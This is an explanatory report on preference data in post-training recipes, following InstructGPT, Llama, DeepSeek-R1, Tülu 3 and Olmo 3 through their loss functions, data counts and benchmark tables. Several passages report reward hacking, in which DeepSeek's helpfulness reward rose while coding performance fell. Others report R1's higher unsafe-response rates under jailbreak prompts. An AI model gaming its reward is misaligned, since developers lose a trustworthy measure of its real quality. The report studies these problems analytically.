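# Preference data in open post-training recipes after DeepSeek-R1

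## What counts as preference data, and how can reliance on it be measured?

Post-training is all the training that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers use three kinds of data: example responses for the model to imitate, records that one response to a prompt is better than another, and problems whose answers a program can check. The second kind is preference data, and the best-known published recipes relied on it heavily between 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose training centred on problems with checkable answers, and many developers of open models reorganised their pipelines around that method.

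Testing whether preference data went out of use after DeepSeek-R1 requires care in deciding what to count, because preferences come in several forms and developers disclose them unevenly. Fully open developers release their training data and code along with the model's parameters, so outsiders can count the records. For other developers, including those that release only the parameters, outsiders have to rely on the figures the developer chose to publish.

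### What a program can check and what it cannot

If a model is asked what twelve pens cost when three cost €2, a few lines of code can compare its final answer with the correct one, €8. The model might instead be asked to write a tactful email telling a colleague that a committee has turned down her proposal. Code can confirm that the email is under 150 words and mentions her name, but it cannot measure tact.

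Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses, and it works for both requests. Someone writes a worked solution and a well-judged email, and training raises the probability of each word of the response given the prompt. But an example doesn't show what a slightly worse response looks like, and good examples are slow to write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that picking the better of two drafts is often easier than writing one. Each choice produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

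In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates responses, a program checks them, and training makes the responses that pass more likely. This requires no example responses or comparisons between responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), introduced the method under that name as a final stage after SFT and preference tuning.

| Training signal | The pens question | The tactful email |
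|---|---|---|
| SFT example | A worked solution to imitate | A good email to imitate |
| Preference pair | A right answer over a wrong one, or the clearer of two right ones | The more tactful of two drafts |
| Verifiable reward | 1 if the final answer is €8, otherwise 0 | Only for side conditions such as length |
| AI judge | Agreement with the reference answer, or quality of explanation | A score for tact, with or without a rubric |

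### How a pair becomes a training signal

The older route goes through a reward model, which is a model trained to score responses. When its training data are preferences, it is a preference reward model. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the probability that a labeller picks one response over another to the difference between their scores. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

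Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r_\phi$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the tactful email scores 2.0 and the blunt one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the implied probability that a labeller prefers the tactful email is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70, and training would raise the tactful email's score relative to the blunt one's.

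The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing. A higher score therefore means only that a response is better than the alternative, and both emails may still be dreadful.

An RLHF stage is reinforcement learning against such a model, whoever labelled the preferences. (The letters stand for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the labeller need not be human.) The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, generates responses, and the objective is

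$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term measures how far the model has drifted from a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Without this term, training can push the model toward responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the reward scores are unreliable.

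Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution for any reward $r$: the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then normalised. Turned around, that equation expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

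The normalising term $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the pairwise loss uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

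At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the tactful email by 5 and lowers that of the blunt one by 5, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket reaches 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight in each update.

DPO needs no sampling during training, so it takes little compute, but its preference pairs may contain responses the current model would never write. Developers therefore prefer on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained, and some collect new pairs every training round.

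### How a check becomes a training signal

For the pens question the reward is simply 1 or 0. Most open recipes turn it into an update with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant, an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice trained a second large model to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops it and samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each response gets an advantage

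$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) spells out the binary case. If two of eight attempts at the pens question end in €8, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that developers often sample far more responses per prompt under GRPO than in ordinary RLHF, because a response has value only relative to its peers.

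A recipe that uses GRPO may still use preference data, because the formula accepts any rewards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the $r_i$ only as "the rewards" of the group, and a developer can use scores for tact from a preference reward model as readily as ones and zeros.

### Four places where preferences enter

Preference data can influence a model before reinforcement learning begins, through the choice of SFT data. In rejection sampling, the developer samples several responses to each prompt, a preference reward model ranks them, and the top-ranked response becomes an SFT example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes drawing between 10 and 30 responses per prompt. The result looks like any other SFT dataset, so searching a recipe for the word "preference" will miss it. Preferences can also pass between models through distillation, which means training one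 model on the outputs or token probabilities of another. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, applied rejection sampling only to their largest model and then fine-tuned the smaller ones on its selected outputs, so the annotators' preferences shaped the smaller models indirectly.

Training directly on preference pairs, usually with DPO, is the most visible use of preference data because it needs a dataset and normally gets its own heading. The next most visible is training a reward model on the pairs for use in reinforcement learning. The pairs then affect the model through the reward model's scores on new responses, and one set of comparisons can be used for any number of new prompts.

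The remaining entry point is an AI judge, a general language model prompted to score or compare responses, sometimes against a rubric that lists what a good response contains. For the email, the rubric might list "gives the reason for the decision" and "does not blame the reader". A generative reward model is similar, and writes out its reasoning before it gives a score or verdict. A judge's scores order the responses exactly as preferences would, but often no dataset is saved, so there may be no preference pairs to count.

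Developers were already using language models as judges before R1. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade code responses 0 or 1 each for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. Benchmark results fell at first because the filter removed mostly hard prompts, so Meta had to revise responses to the hardest ones until they passed.

### Who or what decides

Neither loss function depends on who or what chose $y_w$. A contractor, a language model and a fixed rule all produce the same three fields, so the number of pairs means little unless the labeller is known.

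People's preference judgements are noisy. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Close calls are also harder to predict. The Llama 2 helpfulness reward model matched annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", close to the 50% expected by chance. Two decent versions of an email would probably fall into the second group. For Llama 3, Meta discarded such near-ties.

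With AI-labelled preferences, a model compares the responses. Humans may contribute only the text of a rubric, an approach that Rafailov and colleagues already listed as established in 2023. Rule-built preferences don't require a person or a model to judge each pair. A rule might prefer the shorter of two correct solutions, for example. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers describes pairs that rank a larger model's response above that of a smaller model from the same family.

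Real datasets mix these sources. Llama 2's annotators compared responses for safety, and Meta then applied a rule that excluded every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one. For part of the Llama 3 data, annotators improved the chosen response, and the edited version automatically ranked first of three.

The training examples for a correctness reward model do not count as preference data. A developer can train such a model to decide whether a response agrees with the reference answer. This is useful because a correct response to the pens question might end in "€8", "eight euros" or "8.00 EUR", and a simple string match would reject two of them. The model learns from data and outputs a reward, but each training label is a fact about a single response. Two correct solutions get the same verdict even if one is much clearer, and the verdict has an absolute meaning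 that a preference score lacks.

Whether data counts as preference data can still depend on how it is used. Training with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions turns a checker's verdicts into rule-built preference pairs. Nathan Lambert, who hosts Interconnects and worked on Ai2's recipes, expects that DPO on verifiable outcomes would work and thinks researchers neglect it because it is "intellectually less appealing".

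### Five measures of reliance

No single number captures how much a recipe depends on preferences. Five measures are available, and they can disagree.

1. Whether the pipeline has a preference step at all. Technical reports usually answer this, but a recipe with five thousand pairs and a recipe with five million both get a yes.
2. How many pairs or prompts the developer used. This is the natural measure of volume and the one that developers most often leave out.
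3. Who labelled them. A recipe can keep its pair count while people drop out of it entirely.
4. What share of reinforcement learning prompts or steps takes its reward from preferences. For InstructGPT the share of prompts was 100%. Llama 3 had no reinforcement learning stage, so there is no share to compute, although human comparisons ran through its whole pipeline.
5. What is lost when the developer removes the step. This comes closest to what "reliance" ordinarily means, and it requires an experiment that few developers publish.

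InstructGPT is an early example of that experiment. Labellers preferred its outputs to those of a same-sized model trained with SFT alone 73.4% of the time. Some of these labellers had also supplied the training comparisons, which should inflate the result, but a separate group who had labelled no training data showed similar preferences. The RLHF stage made the model worse on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, until OpenAI mixed some pretraining data back in. Removing a preference step can therefore make a model much worse on one measure and better on another. Preference data can also enter the same recipe at more than one point. Without its DPO stage, Llama 3 would still be trained on SFT data selected by a reward model.

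Adding the volume figures together would be a mistake because they use different units. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine responses per prompt, so one prompt could yield anywhere from six to 36 pairs. Those 36 pairs are not equivalent to 36 separate judgements, because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled them into the dataset as independent items, this overlap caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass. A prompt in an RLHF stage uses the reward model and requires no new judgement. The number of pairs in a training step depends on batch size, and one step of Llama 2's reward model training used 512. A total would also count some data twice, because Meta trained both the reward model and the DPO stage of Llama 3 on the same comparisons.

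### The baseline before 2025

Three models show what heavy use of human preferences looked like before verifiable rewards took over.

| Model | Human comparisons reported | SFT examples by people | Entry points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Rankings for 33,207 prompts; number of pairs not disclosed | About 13,000 | Reward model in reinforcement learning |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1,418,091 pairs collected by Meta | 27,540 | Choice of SFT data; reward model in reinforcement learning |
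| Llama 3 (2024) | Total not disclosed | Not disclosed | Choice of SFT data; DPO |

OpenAI's figure came from about 40 contractors. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used another 31,144 prompts with no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues say only that the number of pairs is an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts, so a growth rate from InstructGPT to Llama 2 would compare prompts for InstructGPT with pairs for Llama 2.

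A larger total of 2,919,326 comparisons is also cited for Llama 2, but it includes public datasets. More than a third of it comes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and another 33,139 comparisons are labeled "synthetic". The 1.4 million pairs that Meta collected under its own guidelines are a better measure of what it paid people to judge. They outnumber its SFT annotations by about 51 to 1, which was deliberate. Touvron and colleagues compared 180 handwritten examples with the SFT model's outputs, found the outputs often competitive, and concluded that annotators' time was better spent on comparisons. Reward model accuracy was still improving with more data when they stopped.

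Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training, each with new human comparisons, but Meta did not publish the total number of comparisons. Meta's model card for the first Llama 3 release, in April 2024, mentions "over 10M human-annotated examples" in the fine-tuning data. That figure does not separate demonstrations from comparisons, so it cannot be used as a count of pairs.

Meta did publish the mix of human comparisons, which was 82% general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tools, and 5% multilingual prompts. Coding, reasoning and tools, the subjects most obviously suited to checking by a program, therefore made up about 13% of the comparisons, though the general category also held some factual questions and precise instructions that code could partly verify. Meta was already using programs for much of the checkable work. It generated roughly a million synthetic coding dialogues for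 Llama 3, ran the solutions through parsers and unit tests, and added only the dialogues that passed every check to the SFT data.

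## How much preference data did DeepSeek-R1 itself use?

DeepSeek released two models in January 2025. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based rewards alone and used no preference data. It trained DeepSeek-R1, the finished assistant, in four stages. In the last stage, a reward model scored some of the responses. DeepSeek had trained that reward model on 66,000 preference pairs labeled by a language model. Meta had collected about 21 times as many pairs for Llama 2, all from human annotators.

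Only R1-Zero was trained with pure reinforcement learning, although Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes "pure reinforcement learning" as the way DeepSeek created R1. Outsiders knew little about the training data at first. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model's reasoning, could describe R1-Zero's training problems only as "reasoning data from unknown sources". *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in September 2025 with a long supplement, supplied most of the missing counts.

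### R1-Zero and its rule-based rewards

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind its V3 assistant. It skipped SFT because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored, according to its preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 sampled responses to each. A program scored the responses by comparing maths answers with a reference and running code against test cases. The model also received an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

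DeepSeek deliberately kept learned reward models out of this run. Guo and colleagues write that in large-scale reinforcement learning, such models are susceptible to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without giving better responses. Retraining the reward model to counter this would also take a lot of compute and complicate the pipeline.

R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its output was unpleasant to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, which its rewards didn't cover. DeepSeek designed R1's extra stages to fix these weaknesses.

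### Where people and models judged R1's training data

DeepSeek calls the intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Stage | Checkpoint | People's part | A model's part | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start SFT | Dev1 | Rewrote some reasoning traces and checked the rest | Rewrote further traces in the same style | None |
| First reinforcement learning stage | Dev2 | None reported | None reported | None |
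| Second SFT stage | Dev3 | Checked non-reasoning responses | Marked some reasoning answers against references | None |
| Second reinforcement learning stage | R1 | Not disclosed | Labelled preference pairs | 66,000 |

The cold-start stage gave the model a readable way of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek calls the motive "primarily product-driven". Users like reasoning in the first person, so R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. DeepSeek concedes that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should. DeepSeek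 reports "thousands" of cold-start examples, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a figure above 100,000.

The rewritten traces reflect a lot of human taste, but DeepSeek reports using them only as examples to imitate, not as preference data. Each original trace and its improved version would have made a natural preference pair.

In the first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to the rule-based rewards it had used for R1-Zero. This reward is the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. When DeepSeek tested it on a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model, maths results held steady and coding results fell slightly, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable output. The reward reflects a human preference, but DeepSeek computed it with a formula and used no preference comparisons.

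For the second SFT stage, DeepSeek sampled solutions from Dev2 and kept the correct ones, which yielded about 600,000 reasoning examples. When no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the reference answer and returned "correct" or "incorrect". These AI judgments cover only correctness, so they don't count as preference data.

Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek took an undisclosed share of these from V3's SFT dataset. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the earlier DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote V3's non-reasoning responses and human annotators verified them. For certain tasks, DeepSeek then prompted V3 to add a chain of thought before the answer, and annotators checked the accuracy of those outputs too. Any preferences that had shaped V2.5 or V3 could therefore have influenced R1. An internal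 R1 model had also generated the reasoning examples for V3.

Dev3 learned from solutions that Dev2 had generated, but it did not start from Dev2's weights, because DeepSeek ran both SFT stages on V3-Base.

### What share of the reinforcement learning data was general?

DeepSeek lists its reinforcement learning prompts by type in the supplement.

| Type | Prompts | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
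| Maths | 26K | Match with a reference answer |
| Code | 17K | Test cases |
| STEM | 22K | Correct multiple-choice option |
| Logic | 15K | Automatic check of an option or number |
| General | 66K | Reward models |

General prompts, which include creative writing, editing and role-play, make up 66,000 of the 146,000 prompts, or about 45%. The accompanying text mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems "along with" the 17,000 algorithm questions, and 12,000 harmlessness questions in addition to the 66,000 about helpfulness. It is unclear whether the table already includes the bug-fixing and harmlessness questions.

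| Way of counting | General prompts | All prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table as printed | 66K | 146K | 45% |
| Bug-fixing problems added | 66K | 154K | 43% |
| Harmlessness questions added | 78K | 158K | 49% |
| Both added | 78K | 166K | 47% |
| Both added, only helpfulness counted as preference-scored | 66K | 166K | 40% |

All five counts probably overstate how much preference rewards mattered in training, because they describe the pool of available prompts. R1's final stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues say that the final stage kept most settings from the first reinforcement learning stage, which used 32 questions per step. If the batch size stayed the same, the last 400 steps used 12,800 questions. Even if all of them had been general prompts, that would be less than a fifth of the 66,000,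 and DeepSeek was also still training on reasoning problems in those steps.

Preference rewards were active for 24% of the steps in the final stage. DeepSeek has not disclosed the length of the first reinforcement learning stage, so the share for R1 as a whole is lower by an unknown amount. R1-Zero's outputs supplied the cold-start data, and if its 10,400 steps are also counted, the share is at most 3%.

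The list of prompts may also be incomplete. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, a total of 332,800 questions counting repeats, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes over the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the table contains only 80,000 reasoning prompts, or 88,000 with the bug-fixing problems. DeepSeek doesn't explain the gap. Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a published commentary that faults the paper for not disclosing its training data clearly, and the criticism looks fair on this point. DeepSeek released only samples of its prompts, so nobody outside the company can check the count.

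### Who labelled the preferences?

DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. For the helpfulness model, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to compare two candidate responses to each prompt. The judging instructions, printed in the supplement, tell V3 to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it and correct any mistakes. V3 then assesses whether each candidate is helpful, relevant and concise, and creative where needed. It returns one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one candidate through a tie to "significantly better" for the other.

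Language models often favour whichever response comes first or is longer. To counter this, DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and averaged the scores. It also made sure that chosen and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the dataset. It discarded near-ties, as Meta did for Llama 3, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. DeepSeek doesn't say how the verdicts map to numbers. If they run from −2 to +2, a pair was kept only if its average verdict was stronger than "slightly better".

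This left 66,000 pairs, and DeepSeek trained the reward model on them for one pass. The prompts in these pairs were all non-reasoning questions from public datasets and from users who had consented to share their data. The reinforcement learning data also contains 66,000 general prompts, but DeepSeek does not disclose whether they are the same prompts.

Guo and colleagues write that they use reward models "to capture human preferences", but the only judgements they report for these pairs came from V3. Human preferences reached the reward model indirectly, through the wording of the judging instructions and through V3's training.

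DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. It does not disclose who or what applied the labels. The supplement says both reward models were trained on ranked responses, but the main paper says the safety model was trained to classify one response at a time. The main paper's account is more specific, and if it is right, the 106,000 labels are not preference data. They don't belong with the verifiable rewards either, because no simple program could judge whether a response is safe.

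In the last 400 steps, one of these two models supplied the reward for each general prompt. The safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, because harmful content can appear anywhere. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, so it had little influence on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

On DeepSeek's own safety test questions, without an external filter, 25.2% of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 17.6% of V3's. When DeepSeek added jailbreak instructions, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, the figures rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. DeepSeek published no safety results for Dev3, so these figures don't show how much the safety reward contributed. R1 might have been even less safe without it.

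R1's pipeline has no DPO stage. In the Interconnects conversation, Finbarr Timbers says DPO disappeared from the leading recipes around this time, when preferences became part of the reward for reinforcement learning.

### Why did DeepSeek stop after 400 steps?

DeepSeek limited preference rewards because it had seen the helpfulness model fail under longer training. A plot in the supplement shows a run of about 700 steps in which the reward score rises while the pass rate on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, falls. DeepSeek gives no exact values, but the pass-rate axis runs only from 0.28 to 0.36, so the drop is at most eight percentage points.

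DeepSeek's explanation is that the reward model contains systematic errors. A model that trains against it for long enough learns to produce whatever the reward model scores too highly. GRPO's comparison of responses within a group doesn't prevent this, because it uses the same faulty scores.

The plot gives some support to that account, but less than the label "reward hacking" implies. It shows that coding got worse, but not that people liked the general responses less, which would be the direct test. DeepSeek also doesn't say whether the run included coding problems with rule-based rewards. If it didn't, some of the decline could be ordinary forgetting. Either way, more training steps against this reward model damaged a skill DeepSeek cared about.

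Guo and colleagues therefore use human annotation to create SFT data when a task has no reliable reward, as in writing, and run reinforcement learning for only "hundreds of steps". They found two kinds of check robust enough for long training: rules, and a language model that compares short answers with a reference. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that one researcher similarly considers people's reading preferences an imperfect fit for reward-based training because they are subjective.

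### Which stage moved which score?

Guo and colleagues tested every checkpoint. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo compares pairs of responses, and a higher score means more wins. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and CNMO 2024 is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
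|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

R1-Zero is strikingly weak on the first three rows. V3, which has the same base model and a more conventional post-training recipe, scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval and 85.5 on Arena-Hard. On IF-Eval, R1-Zero did worse than the untuned base model, which scored 58.6.

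After only SFT on the edited cold-start traces, Dev1 scored 25.4 points higher than R1-Zero on AlpacaEval and 23.4 higher on Arena-Hard, but 18.9 lower on AIME and 30.1 lower on CNMO. DeepSeek attributes the loss in reasoning to the small size of the cold-start dataset. The final R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME but lower on CNMO and GPQA Diamond.

The first reinforcement learning stage recovered 15 points on AIME, but it added only 5.7 on AlpacaEval and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 3.8. The second SFT stage changed most of these scores modestly, though it raised the score on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing benchmark, from 25.6 to 44.8.

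The final stage added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard, while AIME rose by 1.7. The preference rewards may account for all of the gain on the two judged benchmarks, since the first reinforcement learning stage used rule-based rewards and produced no comparable gain. But the final stage ran for 1,300 steps before DeepSeek added preference rewards, and it published no scores from that point, so the effect of the rewards can't be separated from that of the earlier steps. The Codeforces rating also rose by 283, the largest jump of any stage, although Guo and colleagues call the improvements in code and maths marginal. That rise could have come from the first 1,300 steps or from the mixed steps after them.

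Some of the 16.7 points on Arena-Hard may also reflect a better match to the benchmark's style of judging. V3 labelled the preference pairs with a prompt in Arena-Hard's format, so DeepSeek trained R1 toward the verdicts of one AI judge and then tested it with another AI judge using the same format. Human votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, suggest that R1's quality was real. On 24 January 2025, it tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 in the ranking that adjusts for response style. DeepSeek reports no such votes for Dev3, the checkpoint before R1's final training stage, so the votes don't show how much that stage contributed.

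## How did Ai2's use of preference data change from Tülu 3 to Olmo 3?

Ai2 used nearly as many preference pairs after DeepSeek-R1 as before it. But a fixed rule replaced GPT-4o for much of the labelling, and the reinforcement learning stage that followed used several times as many prompts as before. Ai2's recipes allow an unusually direct comparison because it published its training data both before and after R1. Tülu 3 came out in November 2024, two months before R1, and Olmo 3 in late 2025.

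It isn't a controlled comparison. Tülu 3 is a recipe applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, while Olmo 3 starts from base models that Ai2 pretrained itself. Olmo 3 also comes in three versions. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. For the third, RL-Zero, Ai2 ran reinforcement learning straight on the base model, with no preference pairs. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give these totals:

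| Model | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning prompts | What ranked the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 939,344 | 271,409 | 29,946 | Mostly GPT-4o |
| Tülu 3 70B | 939,344 | 334,302 | 29,946 | Mostly GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | 104,869 | A rule based on model size |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 171,950 | The same rule, plus a GPT-4.1 judge |

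("8B" means eight billion parameters.) People labelled none of these pairs, so human preference labels had already gone from Ai2's recipe before R1 appeared.

### How Tülu 3 built its pairs

Ai2 began with about 271,000 prompts for the 8B model. Some had been used in SFT, some were unused prompts from the same sources, and some came from other public collections. Ai2 also made new prompts by adding constraints, such as a word limit, to existing ones.

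For each prompt, Ai2 collected responses from four models picked at random from a pool of open and proprietary models. For some prompts, Tülu's SFT model supplied one of the responses. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and Ai2 averaged the four ratings. Ai2 used the response with the highest average as the chosen response and picked the rejected one at random from those with a lower average.

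Suppose four drafts of the tactful email average 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.0. GPT-4o never compares two drafts directly. The 4.5 draft is chosen, and the rejected draft is picked at random from the other three, so the difference in quality between them may be large or small.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's ratings at roughly $10,000, or just under four cents per pair.

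Nearly 20,000 pairs in the 8B mix, about 7%, needed no ratings. Ai2 took prompts with a checkable constraint and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with the constraint relaxed. A response to the rewritten prompt served as the rejected response to the original. For example, if the original asked for an email under 150 words, the rejected response would be one written without that limit. Ai2 also made preference pairs for similar synthetic prompts in maths and coding, but left them out because they didn't improve scores in either.

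### Which choices mattered

Adding pairs helped only when they came with new prompts. Lambert and colleagues recombined the responses in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to get 383,000 pairs from the same 64,000 prompts. Average performance was about the same as with 64,000 pairs, and scores on three benchmarks fell slightly. Using more unique prompts, however, raised scores, and prompts that the model hadn't seen during SFT worked slightly better than ones reused from SFT.

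On-policy data also helped. On the same prompts, mixes in which Tülu's SFT model wrote one of the two responses beat a mix written entirely by other models. But only 19,444 of the pairs in the final mixes are labeled on-policy.

The choice of judge made little difference. Ai2 had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 57.3 on average, and the one trained on labels from Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest judge, scored 56.6.

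Lambert and colleagues also regenerated the responses and labels for existing datasets, including HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which people had labelled. Training on the regenerated versions gave better results than training on the originals. The improvement doesn't show that GPT-4o labels better than people do, because the responses changed along with the labels.

The training algorithm mattered more than the judge. Ai2 tested several on an early SFT model with an average score of 55.7. Ordinary DPO lowered the score to 55.2, and the best run of PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 55.5. Only a length-normalised version of DPO improved on the starting model, with 57.3. It divides each response's term by its number of tokens, $|y|$:

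$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In ordinary DPO, length alone can affect the loss because a longer response has more tokens whose probabilities can shift. Dividing by length reduces that effect. It also makes the terms much smaller, so Ai2 set $\beta$ to 5 rather than the 0.1 it used for ordinary DPO. The method was sensitive to its settings, and one combination lowered the score to 46.8.

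In a later comparison, PPO performed almost as well as DPO, but it needed about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO needed four hours on one. Ai2 kept DPO for preference data and used PPO for verifiable rewards.

### What each stage of Tülu 3 added

MATH contains competition problems and GSM8K grade-school word problems. The averages cover Ai2's whole development suite.

| Score | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
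|---|---|---|---|
| 8B average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70B average | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405B average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| 8B, MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8B, IF-Eval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

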